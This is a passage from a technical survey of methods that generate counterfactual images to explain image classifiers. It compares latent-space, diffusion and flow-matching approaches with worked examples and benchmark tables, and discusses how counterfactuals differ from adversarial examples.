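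These checks are good evidence that the latent search changes features that other models also associate with the target class. They are weaker evidence about the explained classifier, because if it relied on a feature that no other model uses, an accurate counterfactual would show that feature and fail the first check.

Another experiment used a network that counts pedestrians in footage from a shopping mall. When the latent codes were changed to raise the count, new figures appeared at the edges of the picture or around dark areas. Changing pixels instead added no figures but made the network mark heads where nobody was standing. A second, separately trained network did not make this mistake on the pixel edits, and its results for the figures produced by the latent search largely matched those of the first.

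### Penalties, and classifiers trained on codes

REVISE, which Shalmali Joshi and colleagues proposed in 2019, also changes the code but adds a penalty for moving away from the original. Theobald and colleagues write its objective as

$$L\bigl(C(G(z')),\,y'\bigr)+\lambda\,d\bigl(x,\,G(z')\bigr),$$

where L is the loss for missing the target label y′, C the classifier, G the generator and d the distance between the two images. With λ near zero, this becomes the search of Dombrowski and colleagues, who compared the two on CelebA using the same flow and classifier and a confidence threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.99. A larger λ kept the images closer to the originals. But the support vector machine then agreed with the new label less often, and the search took longer. This penalty brings back the choice of a distance and a weight, though it still can't guarantee the closest image, since the search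 can settle in a local minimum.

Theobald and colleagues think that REVISE has a deeper problem, which they call a plateau effect. If a picture changes steadily from a 3 into an 8, the classifier's confidence that it is an 8 may jump from near 0 to near 1 partway through and then stay flat, because the classifier saw few training images like the intermediate stages. The search then reaches its threshold and stops while the digit is still unconvincing. A generator does not fix this, because it narrows the gap between the classes without making the classifier's confidence rise more gradually.

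Clarity replaces the classifier with several trained directly on the codes of a variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder that learns a smooth latent space. It follows the gradient of their average loss plus a distance penalty on the code. The codes had 16 numbers for MNIST and 512 for CelebA. On MNIST, classification from the codes was 98% accurate, compared with 99% from pixels. In the published examples, a version of REVISE with several classifiers produced an unrealistic 0 from an 8 and an ambiguous 9 from a 0, and when changing hair colour it sometimes also changed the person's sex or added make-up. Clarity's images look better, but its developers' comparison rests on six examples from each collection, and they chose the penalty weights by eye.

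A classifier trained on codes can't replace one already used on photographs, and Theobald and colleagues say that Clarity does not apply to the latter. If the existing classifier gives a half-finished 8 a confidence of 99%, a user may need to know that. Similarly, the make-up could be a fault in the search, or it could show that the pixel classifier associates make-up with blond hair.

In their method, Counterfactual Attacks, Goldwasser and Hooker keep the existing classifier and drop the penalty. They update the code with the same gradient step as Dombrowski and colleagues, and aim for a method that is easy to apply with a ready-made generator. On MNIST, they used an autoencoder with a 64-number code and trained the classifier for only one pass through the data, so that it would make enough mistakes to study. The classifier labeled one 6 as a 0. As the search raised the score for "6", the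 stroke at the top left gradually grew longer in the intermediate pictures.

Goldwasser and Hooker also measure how much the edit changes each labelled attribute, such as smiling or wearing glasses. They train a model to predict the attribute. The attribute's score is the model's prediction for the counterfactual minus its prediction for the original, divided by the range of values the attribute can take. If the predicted probability of glasses rises from 0.1 to 0.7, the score for glasses is 0.6. Averaging these scores over many pictures can reveal a pattern that one picture would not. However, the scores measure changes in the image, some of which may have had no effect on the classifier.

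### Errors before the first edit

All of these searches start from a code for the original photograph. A flow can calculate this code exactly. An autoencoder's encoder only approximates it, and most GANs have no encoder at all, so somebody has to search for a code whose image resembles the photograph. One common approach, known as GAN inversion, minimises

$$\|h(g(\hat z))-h(x)\|,$$

where ẑ is a candidate code and h gives the internal features that another network computes from an image. The search can get stuck in a poor solution, and two different pictures may have nearly the same features.

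Dombrowski and colleagues show what this does to portraits. With one GAN, the reconstruction of a person with a raised or otherwise unusual arm did not reproduce the arm properly, and a detailed background changed as well. The counterfactuals changed the background even more. Their difference maps for these generators compare the counterfactual with the reconstruction, so the maps leave out whatever the encoding had already altered. If x̃ is the reconstruction, the full change is

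$$x'-x=(x'-\tilde x)+(\tilde x-x),$$

and only the first bracket comes from the search.

The second bracket can affect the label too. Suppose the classifier's confidence in "blond" is 0.1 for the photograph and 0.45 for its reconstruction. A search with a threshold of 0.5 then has to raise the confidence by only 0.05, and the resulting edit may look misleadingly small. If the reconstruction already passes the threshold, the algorithm of Goldwasser and Hooker would return it unedited as the counterfactual, because the algorithm checks the score before its first step. Running the classifier on the reconstruction and showing the reconstruction beside the original would expose both problems.

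Dombrowski and colleagues used StyleGAN to produce portraits of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels but reduced each one to 64 by 64 before passing it to the classifier, which therefore received one pixel for every 256 in the picture that a person sees. The generator supplied most of the fine detail, so changes in individual strands of hair or the texture of the skin tell us little about the classifier.

### Adding a density to the latent search

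A short code keeps the search within the generator's range, but some codes in that range still produce poor pictures. Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, try to avoid such codes with a method called PLACE. They encode images with an autoencoder and train a flow on the codes, which gives each code z′ a density p_F(z′ | ỹ) for the target class ỹ. The search then minimises

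$$\lambda_1\max\bigl(0.5+\epsilon-p_d(\tilde y\mid\tilde x),\,0\bigr)+\lambda_2\|z-z'\|_2-\lambda_3\log p_F(z'\mid\tilde y)+\lambda_4\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,\tilde x).$$

The first term is zero once the classifier's confidence p_d in the target class exceeds one half by a small margin ε. The second and fourth keep the code and the image x̃ near the originals, and the third steers the search toward codes that are common in the target class. PLACE leaves the classifier unchanged, so it can explain one already in use.

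Lenkiewicz and colleagues compared it with REVISE and Clarity on CelebA, where the task was to change whether the classifier detected a smile. All three methods flipped every label.

| Method | LPIPS (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | Log density of the code (higher is better) | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 0.952 | 442.67 | −1909 | 4,269 |
| Clarity | 0.244 | 105.01 | −2210 | 10,424 |
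| PLACE | 0.210 | 124.27 | −1951 | 7,526 |

PLACE has the best LPIPS score, but LPIPS is part of what it minimises. Clarity was the slowest, although Theobald and colleagues had described it as ten times faster than REVISE. The discrepancy may arise because the new timing includes training Clarity's classifiers. On MNIST, PLACE reached a clearly higher density than the others (−121, compared with −134 for Clarity and −136 for REVISE), but moved somewhat further from the original.

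The REVISE row undermines the idea behind the density term, since Lenkiewicz and colleagues present higher density as evidence that counterfactuals are plausible. On CelebA, REVISE's codes had the highest density of the three, but its images were by far the worst by both LPIPS and FID. The flow assigned high target-class density to codes that decoded to pictures unlike real portraits. Density over codes can mislead in much the same way as density over pixels, which is higher for heavily blurred photographs than for sharp ones.

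## How do diffusion and flow models produce counterfactual images?

A diffusion model can start from the photograph itself. We add enough noise to hide the photograph's details but not its overall layout, and the model then removes the noise while the classifier influences the result. A search in latent space has to start from a code that reproduces the photograph, and with most generators the reproduction loses details.

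### Noising and denoising

A diffusion model has a series of noise levels, numbered from 1 to T. The noised image at level t is

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon,$$

where x is the photograph, ε is Gaussian noise, and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, describe the usual training. A network ε_θ sees the noised image and tries to predict the noise, with the squared error as its loss. Solving the formula for x and inserting the predicted noise gives an estimate of the clean image:

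$$\hat x=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

Many clean images could have produced the same noised one. Let x̄ be their average, weighted by how probable each is given x_t. For any guess m, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb E\|x-m\|^2=\mathbb E\|x-\bar x\|^2+\|\bar x-m\|^2.$$

Only the last term depends on the guess, and it is zero when m = x̄. A perfectly trained network therefore gives the average as its estimate. If the noise hides whether a mouth is open or closed, the estimate shows a blurred mixture of the two.

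An average of real images can lie off the manifold, as the circle of radius 1 shows. The original is again (1, 0), and the classifier gives the target label wherever the first number is at most 0.5. Suppose the data are spread evenly around the circle and the random noise happens to be zero, so that the noised point is √ᾱ_t times the original. A perfect denoiser, which can't know that the noise was zero, gives these results:

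| ᾱ_t | Estimate of the clean point | Chance that full denoising ends in the target region |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | (0.94, 0) | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | (0.45, 0) | 39% |
| 0.1 | (0.06, 0) | 64% |

All three estimates lie inside the circle. The second and third have the target label, although nobody has tried to change the original. A classifier applied to these estimates can therefore indicate success too early.

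Full denoising repeats the estimate. After each one, the model takes a small step to a lower noise level, adds a little fresh noise, and estimates again. Each step leaves fewer possible clean images, so their average becomes sharper, until the point reaches the circle at a place that depends on the fresh noise. The upper and lower parts of the target region are equally likely. This tie would stall a gradient search at (1, 0), but in denoising the random seed, the number from which the computer generates its noise, determines which part the point reaches.

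### How much noise to add

With little noise, the result stays close to the original and rarely reaches the target class without strong classifier guidance. Adding more noise lets the image change more freely but preserves less of the original person's appearance.

Two recent methods show this trade-off when adding or removing a smile in CelebA-HQ, a higher-quality version of the CelebA portraits. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mixes the noise with the pixels, while *CLEAR*, by the same research group, mixes it with a compressed code.

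| Share of noise in the mixture | FiRe: flip rate | FiRe: FID | FiRe: attributes changed | CLEAR: flip rate | CLEAR: FID | CLEAR: attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87.3% | 5.37 | 3.16 | 86.4% | 3.40 | 1.42 |
| 40% | 99.9% | 1.98 | 1.22 | 99.6% | 2.18 | 1.30 |
| 60% | 99.9% | 8.14 | 1.78 | 99.9% | 5.42 | 3.27 |

"Attributes changed" is the average number of facial attributes, other than the intended one, that differ afterwards. Both methods work best with 40% noise. With 60%, they still flip nearly every label, but the images look less like real portraits. FiRe changed the most attributes with 20% noise, which is surprising because Zeng and colleagues write that a low noise level preserves the input. Perhaps the classifier had to guide the image for longer because the image could hardly change, and this damaged other features.

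### Steering the denoising

*Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) introduced DiME, on which several later methods build. It works as follows:

1. Add noise to the photograph up to a chosen level, typically 60 out of 200.
2. Make a clean image from the current noisy one by running all the remaining denoising steps.
3. Run the classifier on the clean image and compute the gradient of a loss. The loss is lower when the target class is more probable and when the image resembles the original.
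4. Take one denoising step from the noisy image, shifted in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Go back to step 2 until no noise is left. If the label has not flipped, start again with more weight on the classifier.

DiME needs the second step because the classifier learned from clean images, so its gradients on noisy ones would be unreliable. This step takes a lot of computation, with about 60 denoising steps at level 60, 59 at the next level, and so on, or roughly 1,800 in total. The noise level, the seed and the weights in the loss determine which counterfactual DiME finds. It tries the weights in increasing order and returns the result from the smallest ones that produce a counterfactual.

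DVCE, a method by Augustin and colleagues, avoids the nested denoising by giving the classifier the one-step estimate x̂. It starts halfway through the 200 noise levels and adds a penalty on the sum of all pixel changes, which favours changing few pixels. It also rescales the gradients of the classifier and the penalty to fixed lengths, so that the same settings work for different images and classifiers.

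With an ordinary classifier, this steering hardly changed the image and gave results similar to adversarial examples. Augustin and colleagues therefore bring in a second, robust classifier, whose gradients are less noisy. They take the robust classifier's gradient and, if it is more than 30 degrees from the explained classifier's gradient, turn it until it is exactly 30 degrees away. The resulting direction is

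$$u=\cos 30^\circ\;\hat v+\sin 30^\circ\;\hat w_\perp\approx 0.87\,\hat v+0.5\,\hat w_\perp,$$

where v̂ is the direction of the explained classifier's gradient and ŵ_⊥ is the direction of the part of the robust gradient perpendicular to it. For small steps, moving along u raises the explained classifier's confidence 87% as fast as the steepest direction would.

*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) objects that when the two gradients differ a lot, the counterfactual depends mainly on the robust classifier. The formula gives the explained classifier more weight, but denoising may erase much of its noisy contribution and keep the robust classifier's smoother one. The objection could therefore still be right about what a viewer sees. If so, the robust classifier determines which of the possible visible changes appears, even though the user asked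 about the other classifier.

### Filtering an attack

ACE, the method of *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, starts from an ordinary adversarial attack. As *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) explains, it uses the diffusion model as a filter F_τ, which adds noise to an image up to level τ and then removes it. The attack looks for an image x′ that lowers

$$L_{\text{class}}\bigl(F_\tau(x'),\,y\bigr),$$

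where y is the target class. The filter erases fine adversarial noise before the classifier sees it, so such noise no longer helps the attack. Only changes that survive the filter lower the loss.

In a second stage, ACE compares the result with the original and marks the regions that differ most. It then uses RePaint, an inpainting method in which the diffusion model fills in part of a picture so that it fits the rest. The marked regions keep their edits, and the remaining areas return to the original.

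ACE also needs a penalty on the distance from the original, and the choice of distance affects how often it flips the label. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) lists published results for two versions. In the CelebA smile task, ACE flipped 97.6% of labels with a penalty on the sum of absolute changes and 84.3% with a penalty on straight-line distance. In the task of turning chestnut horses into zebras or the reverse, it flipped 47% with the sum and 81% with the straight-line distance. This may be because a sum favours changing few pixels, which suits editing a mouth better than adding or removing stripes over a whole animal.

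### Replacing nested denoising with masks

MaskDiME keeps DiME's overall procedure but uses the one-step estimate, which reduces the roughly 1,800 denoising steps to about 60. It also restricts the changes to part of the picture. At each noise level, it selects the pixels where the classifier's gradient is largest (the top 5% for smiles and 10% for age) and widens this region slightly to form a mask. It continues the steered denoising inside the mask and inserts the original photograph, with the appropriate amount of noise, everywhere else. A second, smaller mask limits which changes appear in the clean image given to the classifier. MaskDiME recomputes both masks at every step, so the region can move as the expression changes.

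Guo and colleagues tested the parts separately on CelebA smiles:

| Version | FID | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| DiME, with nested denoising | 3.17 | 97.2% |
| One-step estimate, no mask | 95.76 | 55.2% |
| One-step estimate, no mask, gradients 8 times stronger | 15.94 | 100% |
| One-step estimate, stronger gradients, fixed mask | 4.21 | 99.7% |
| Full MaskDiME | 0.71 | 100% |

The second row shows that the one-step estimate can work badly on its own, as expected if it is a blurred average. Stronger gradients restored the flips but damaged the images, and the masks repaired most of this damage. Part of the improvement in FID comes from copying most of each picture from the original, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that large unmodified regions can bias this score.

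MaskDiME was over 30 times faster than DiME on 1,000 CelebA portraits, and 2.5 times faster than FastDiME, an earlier method with one-step estimates. On street scenes, where a classifier decides whether a car should drive on or slow down, MaskDiME flipped the decision every time. Some of the edits changed the colour of a traffic light. But ACE's street scenes had a better FID, 1.02 compared with MaskDiME's 3.19.

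The mask largely determines which of the possible counterfactuals MaskDiME produces. If either darker hair or a beard would flip the label, MaskDiME edits the region where the gradient is larger. The user also has to set the mask's size in advance, which requires a rough idea of how much of the image will change, since a mask that fits a mouth is too small for most hairstyles.

Guo and colleagues measured how much the seed still affects the results by running each method five times with different noise and computing the average LPIPS distance between the outputs. DiME scored 0.214, MaskDiME 0.040 and ACE 0.017. They argue that DiME's score overstates useful variety because DiME often changes irrelevant parts of the background. This is plausible, but five similar results from MaskDiME or ACE are still weak evidence that no other counterfactual exists.

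### Staying at one noise level

In DiME and MaskDiME, the noise falls throughout the search, so early changes are hard to confine to one place and late ones may be too small to alter the expression. FiRe, which Zeng and colleagues published in August 2026, instead keeps the noise at 40% and improves the same noisy image up to 15 times.

FiRe gets its clean images from a relative of diffusion called flow matching. In its simplest form, flow matching draws a straight line from a noise sample z₀ to a real image z₁:

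$$z_t=(1-t)\,z_0+t\,z_1,\qquad \frac{dz_t}{dt}=z_1-z_0.$$

A network v(z, t) learns to predict this velocity from the current point and time. Many lines pass near the same point, so the network again learns an average, and the paths it produces usually curve. Following the predicted velocity from t = 0 to t = 1 generates an image. No new noise is added along the way, so each starting point leads to one image.

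FiRe uses Pixel Mean Flow, a model designed to reach the end of such a path in one step. In principle, this avoids the blurred average. In the circle example, a path that starts from a noisy point on the horizontal axis to the right of the centre would end at (1, 0), which is on the circle, rather than at (0.45, 0).

In each round, the classifier examines the clean image, and its gradient determines both the region to edit and the direction of the change. Regions from earlier rounds stay editable in the noisy image, so that FiRe does not abandon a half-finished smile. A separate mask with soft edges controls which changes appear in the clean image. The strength of the push in round k, counting from zero, is

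$$\eta_k=\eta\;\frac{k}{K-1}\;\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{0.85-p}{0.85}\right),$$

where η is the base strength, K is 15, and p is the current confidence in the target class. (The first round uses 0.3η.) Halfway through, with a confidence of 0.425, the push has a quarter of its base strength. FiRe returns the first image with a confidence of at least 0.85.

On CelebA-HQ smiles, turning off this stopping rule raised the FID from 1.98 to 3.47 and the number of changes to other attributes from 1.22 to 1.42, while the flip rate stayed at 99.9%. The masks mattered more than the fixed noise level. Without masks, keeping the noise fixed gave an FID of 19.13, compared with 31.49 when the noise fell. Adding FiRe's masks lowered the FID to 3.97.

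Zeng and colleagues report that FiRe is about three times faster than MaskDiME and needs an eighth of the computation. These figures exclude training Pixel Mean Flow, which took between 8.5 and 20.4 hours per data set on four graphics processors, whereas MaskDiME can reuse existing models. On chest X-rays from CheXpert, both methods removed the signs of a pacemaker well enough to flip every label. FiRe had the better FID, 17.4 compared with 22.0.

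### Compressed images

Other methods work on codes from an autoencoder, as many text-to-image systems do. Each code is much smaller than the picture but keeps its spatial layout, so denoising it takes less computation. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) introduced an early method of this type, LDCE. It compares the classifier's gradients with what the diffusion model associates with the target class, and filters out patches where the two disagree, so it tends to leave out features that only the explained classifier associates with the class.

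The autoencoder can also alter parts of the picture that nobody meant to edit when it decodes the image. ECED, the method of *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, chooses small, important regions in advance and masks the rest during denoising. According to *CLEAR*, ECED also adjusts the decoder separately for each photograph to preserve the background, which uses up some of the time that the short codes save.

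CLEAR, from October 2026, is itself a latent method and uses flow matching. It mixes the photograph's code with 40% noise and follows the flow back to a clean code in 20 steps. At each step, it decodes a one-step estimate of the result and runs the classifier on it. Let v be the flow's velocity and u the direction in which the classifier pushes. If u points partly against v, CLEAR splits u into a part parallel to v and a part perpendicular to it, and weakens only the parallel part:

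$$\hat u=u_\perp+(1-\beta)\,u_\parallel,\qquad \beta=\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{-\cos(u,v)}{0.5}\right).$$

For example, let v = (1, 0) and u = (−1, 4). The cosine is about −0.24, so β is 0.49 and û is (−0.51, 4). If u is instead (−4, 1), which points almost directly against the flow, β is 1 and û is (0, 1). CLEAR then caps the length of the push at the length of v.

On CelebA-HQ smiles, leaving the opposing part unchanged gave a flip rate of 99.7% and an FID of 4.47. Removing it completely gave 95.6% and 3.66. CLEAR's intermediate rule gave 99.6% and 2.18. The two directions conflicted more often late in the process, but those conflicts were usually weaker.

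CLEAR also updates a region at each step and restricts the classifier's push to it. After decoding, it copies all pixels outside the final region from the photograph, so they match exactly. *CLEAR* acknowledges that this match doesn't show whether the region is right. The region and the noise level limit which counterfactuals are possible, and the rule for conflicts favours edits that the flow model would make anyway.

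Published results on CelebA-HQ smiles allow a rough comparison:

| Method | FID | Other attributes changed | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 18.1 | 2.63 | 97.0% |
| ACE, sum of absolute changes | 3.21 | 1.56 | 95.0% |
| LDCE | 13.6 | 2.44 | not reported |
| ECED | 7.56 | 1.32 | not reported |
| MaskDiME | 2.51 | 1.41 | 99.4% |
| FiRe | 1.98 | 1.22 | 99.9% |
| CLEAR | 2.18 | 1.30 | 99.6% |

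The last three methods come from overlapping teams at the Technical University of Denmark, who tested their own methods. CLEAR's published comparison leaves out FiRe, which has a slightly better FID. CLEAR is 2.5 times faster than MaskDiME and needs no extra training. It also handles larger changes, with an FID of 24.3 on the horses and zebras compared with 82.4 for the better version of LDCE. RCSB, an image-space method that restricts edits to chosen regions, reached an FID of 8.0 there but flipped fewer labels (94.7% compared with 99.9%).

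### Changing the label inside the flow

LeapFactual, Cao and colleagues' method, uses no classifier gradients. It trains a flow that takes the classifier's label as an extra input, so the same network can carry noise to the codes of 6s or 8s. To turn a 6 into an 8, it follows the flow backwards with the label "6", which removes the class information, and then forwards with the label "8". Cao and colleagues call the backward pass lifting, the forward pass landing, and the two together a leap.

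Suppose each image's code is a single number, and the codes of 6s have a Gaussian distribution around −2 and those of 8s have one around 2, both with variance 1. A 6 with the code −2.5 is 0.5 below the mean for 6s, so it maps to −0.5 and then to 1.5, which is 0.5 below the mean for 8s. The class has changed, but what Cao and colleagues call the "residual" information, such as the style of handwriting, has stayed the same.

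They prove that an optimally trained flow loses exactly the class information it receives as a label. But the theorem is about how much information remains, so it doesn't show that the same lifted code stands for the same handwriting in both classes. In the jaw and forehead example, a quarter turn kept all the information about a person but changed what each number meant.

A full leap often changes more than necessary, so LeapFactual scales down the velocity and makes many small leaps, checking the label after each one. At a tenth of the full velocity, each leap in the example moves the code about 0.3 towards the 8s. If the classifier's boundary is at 0, the label flips after about eight leaps. The current and target labels then match, so lifting and landing cancel out and the code stops close to the boundary, where an image may be an unconvincing 8.

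An optional second stage makes the landing slightly stronger than the lifting, which moves the image further into the target class. Cao and colleagues call the results "reliable" counterfactuals. They tested both kinds on photographs of galaxies in ten classes, with a classifier that was 81.1% accurate after training on a fifth of the data. When they retrained it with all the ordinary counterfactuals added, its accuracy fell to 79.7%, while adding the reliable ones raised it to 82.4%. The reliable images were better examples of their classes, which makes them more useful for improving the classifier, but they show the original classifier's decision boundary less precisely.

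On Morpho-MNIST, a handwritten digit dataset with shape measurements, LeapFactual reached the intended label in 98.7% of cases, compared with 82.8% for a latent gradient search. Its average relative error in stroke thickness was 0.08, compared with 0.17 for the gradient search. The second stage raised LeapFactual's success rate to 99.1% but changed the shapes more.

Because LeapFactual needs only labels, Cao and colleagues suggest that the "classifier" could be a group of people. To test this, they used CLIP, a model that compares images with text, in place of people to judge whether faces were smiling. After 20 leaps, 99.3% of 1,024 faces had the intended label. But they trained the flow on 20,000 faces labelled by CLIP, which people would take a long time to label by hand. The flow also learns one classifier's labels, so a different classifier generally needs a new flow. *CounterFlow* (2026)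 also conditions flow matching on the target.

### One counterfactual for each direction

*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) presents DiDAE, a method that produces several counterfactuals for a photograph. DiDAE represents the photograph with two codes. A foundation model, a large model trained for general use (CLIP, in the case of portraits), produces a code z for the content. Running a diffusion model backwards produces a noise image that stores the remaining details. The diffusion model can then approximately rebuild the photograph from both codes, or produce an edited version if z changes.

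DiDAE divides the space of content codes into directions v_k, which ideally correspond to separate features such as hair or a beard. It imitates the explained classifier with a simple linear score w·z, whose sign gives the label. For each direction, it then makes the change

$$z'=z-\frac{2\,w\cdot z}{w\cdot v_k}\,v_k,$$

which exactly reverses the score. Suppose darker hair has weight 1, a beard has weight 0.5, and the photograph's score is −1. DiDAE produces one picture in which the hair changes by 2 and another in which the beard changes by 4. A user who sees both can tell that the classifier responds to either feature. If a direction had a weight of only 0.01, the change would have to be 200, which would probably give a code unlike that of any real portrait. Somebody therefore has to choose which directions to use.

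The formula needs no repeated gradient steps, so DiDAE is very fast. Bender and Morik compared it with other methods on classifiers that had learned to rely on a person's sex when detecting blond hair. Sex matched the label in 98% of the classifiers' training data. They counted a flip only if a second classifier, trained from scratch to imitate the first, also changed its label, which excludes noise that changes only one network's label.

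| Method | Such flips, ordinary network (ResNet-18) | Such flips, classifier built on CLIP | Images per second, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 20.0% | 10.5% | 0.01 |
| ACE | 26.5% | 11.5% | 0.01 |
| FastDiME | 12.0% | 11.5% | 1.25 |
| SCE | 92.0% | not applicable | 0.02 |
| DiDAE | 42.0% | 49.0% | 12.04 |

SCE (Smooth Counterfactual Explorer) is an earlier method by Bender and colleagues that smooths the classifier's gradients. Bender and Morik write that SCE "slightly outperforms" DiDAE, but on the ordinary network SCE's rate is more than twice DiDAE's. They suggest that DiDAE loses detail when it runs the diffusion model backwards and that some of its edits produce codes outside the range the decoder can handle. The linear imitation may also contribute, since reversing its score doesn't guarantee that the real classifier changes its label.

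The figures for DiME and ACE are far below the flip rates of 95% or more that both reached on CelebA-HQ smiles. The classifiers and tasks differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that many diffusion-generated images that flip one classifier's prediction do not flip that of a second classifier that learned the same behaviour.

DiDAE still depends on how the code is divided into directions. Bender and Morik align the directions with feature labels when they have them, and otherwise use the directions in which the codes vary most. In a test on images of a small square at different positions, the method without labels mixed horizontal and vertical position. They point out that no unique answer exists, since two diagonal directions describe a position just as well as a horizontal and a vertical one. With diagonal directions, the same picture would have different counterfactuals,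 in which the square moves diagonally.

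## Why can a plausible image still be an adversarial example?

Classifiers also make mistakes on plausible images, and a search for a changed label can find those mistakes without leaving the data manifold. In the circle example, suppose people give the target label to every point at least 60 degrees from (1, 0), but the classifier gives it from 50 degrees. A search that starts at 45 degrees and stays on the circle stops just past 50. The result is an on-manifold adversarial example, because it is as plausible as any other point on the circle and the classifier's label has changed, but a person would still give it the original label.

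### Attacks that stay on the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, define such an example by two conditions:

$$f(\tilde x)\neq y\quad\text{and}\quad p(y\mid\tilde x)>p(y'\mid\tilde x)\ \text{ for every other label } y'.$$

Here y is the label of the original image, and p(y | x̃) is the probability that a real picture looking like x̃ has that label. The classifier must change its answer while y remains the most probable label.

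To keep the true label fixed, the researchers trained a separate generator for each class. A generator trained only on 5s should produce only 5s. They then searched for a change to the code that raised the classifier's loss, without moving any number in the code by more than 0.3. They ran this attack on 2,500 test images and, for comparison, an ordinary attack on 1,000. The ordinary attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

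A generator trained on 5s might still produce an image that people read as a 6. The researchers therefore also built FONTS, a data set whose manifold they knew exactly. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by known amounts. The attack could change only those amounts, so every image it produced could have belonged to the data set and showed the original letter. It still found images that the classifier got wrong.

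With learned generators, the attack made changes such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. These examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial ones. On small CelebA portraits, which the classifier sorted into male and female, most results did not look very realistic, so the evidence for faces is weak, although it is strong for letters.

Stutz and colleagues also measured how far the ordinary adversarial examples had moved from the manifold. On FONTS, the nearest point on the manifold was almost always the original image, so the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. They argue that if a well-trained classifier has the same low loss on all real images near the original, its loss has no slope along the manifold, so the gradient can only point away from it.

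They then trained five classifiers at each training set size, from 250 to 40,000 images. As the training set grew, the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack both fell. The pixel attack's success rate hardly depended on the test error, and for one simple type of network it stayed near 100% throughout. Stutz and colleagues conclude that robustness on the manifold is "essentially generalization", meaning ordinary accuracy on new images.

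In the circle example, the classifier is wrong on 20 of the 360 degrees, or 5.6% of the data. An attacker who can move a point by 10 degrees can also fool it on originals between 40 and 50 degrees on either side, which is another 20 degrees. But the attacker's success rate can be much higher than the error rate. If the errors were in strips a tenth of a degree wide, one in every 10 degrees, the classifier would be 99% accurate and the same attacker could fool it on every point. High test accuracy makes on-manifold adversarial examples rarer in these experiments, but it doesn't guarantee that a counterfactual search will avoid them.

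Later evidence is mostly indirect. Zaher and colleagues cite several other studies that found such examples, including a 2023 attack that uses only the classifier's output labels. They also report that earlier latent searches often produce such examples, but they judged this by eye and from comparisons by other networks. Bender and Morik found that many diffusion-made edits flip one classifier's prediction but not its imitation's, which also suggests that plausible edits can be adversarial.

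### Does the meaning of the change draw the line?

If plausible images can be adversarial, something other than the manifold must distinguish an explanation from an adversarial example. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) starts from the fact that both solve the same optimisation problem. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for generating the two are equivalent, and derives upper limits on how much their results can differ.

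Wachter and colleagues argued that adversarial images differ from counterfactuals because they result from a poor choice of distance and do not come from a possible world. Browne and Swift reject both claims. A distance that favours few changes does not help, because an earlier study showed that altering one pixel is usually enough to make a network mislabel an image. Such a change is sparse and visible, but it does not explain the network's decision. Adversarial images can also occur in the real world, since they still work after someone prints them and photographs them with a cheap camera.

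Browne and Swift conclude that an explanation differs from an adversarial example in what the altered numbers mean to people. "If your income had been £45,000" is an explanation because people know what income is, but they learn nothing from "If this pixel had been redder", even though it comes from the same computation. Browne and Swift think a network's hidden units could supply the missing meaning. An explanation might then be that the picture would have been labelled "car" if a unit that responds to hubcaps had been at 0.87 instead of 0.32. But they note that researchers have found few units with such a clear meaning. One unit that lacked it responded to cats and foxes but also to cars.

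Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, objects that both kinds of input exist in both kinds of data. A loan applicant who falsely reports two extra pets to get the loan has made an adversarial example out of perfectly meaningful features. Meanwhile, some methods produce helpful counterfactuals for images without interpreting any hidden units. He proposes a different dividing line:

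- A counterfactual is an input with a different label that is as close to the original as possible.
- An adversarial example is an input with a different label that is within some distance ε of the original and that the classifier gets wrong.

His main argument uses a hypothetical classifier that is always right. It would still have counterfactuals. For a picture of a 3, one might be a similar-looking 9. But it would have no adversarial examples, because it could never be fooled, so the two concepts can't be the same.

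This shows that the concepts differ, but not which images are useful. The four altered images below meet some of the criteria and fail others. The first three are versions of a portrait of a blond person, and each changes the classifier's label from "blond" to "not blond". The fourth is a version of a handwritten 6, and it corrects the classifier's label from "0" to "6".

| Change | Plausible image? | Can a person name the change? | Is the new label wrong? |
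|---|---|---|---|
| Darker hair | yes | yes | no |
| An added beard | yes | yes | yes |
| Invisible noise on the portrait | no | no | yes |
| Invisible noise on the 6 | no | no | no |

If the beard is a small enough change, the second picture is an adversarial example under both Freiesleben's definition and that of Stutz and colleagues. It is also perhaps the most useful of the four, because it shows that the classifier relies on beards. A person learns nothing from the noise on the 6, but it isn't adversarial under either definition, because the new label is correct. A wrong label matters to someone defending the classifier against attack, but someone trying to understand the classifier can sort these cases better by asking Browne and Swift's question, whether a person can say what changed.

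The 8 without its tail therefore explains a fault well, as long as the user knows it is still an 8 and doesn't take the flipped label as proof that the picture now shows another digit. An on-manifold example can also change many details so slightly that nobody can name the change. Some of the altered letters that Stutz and colleagues made with learned generators differ from their originals only in boldness or fine detail.

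Freiesleben describes a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues, which found that adversarial examples can arise from patterns that predict the label in the training data but that people don't use. On this view, the noisy portrait accurately shows what the classifier responds to, even though nobody can interpret it.

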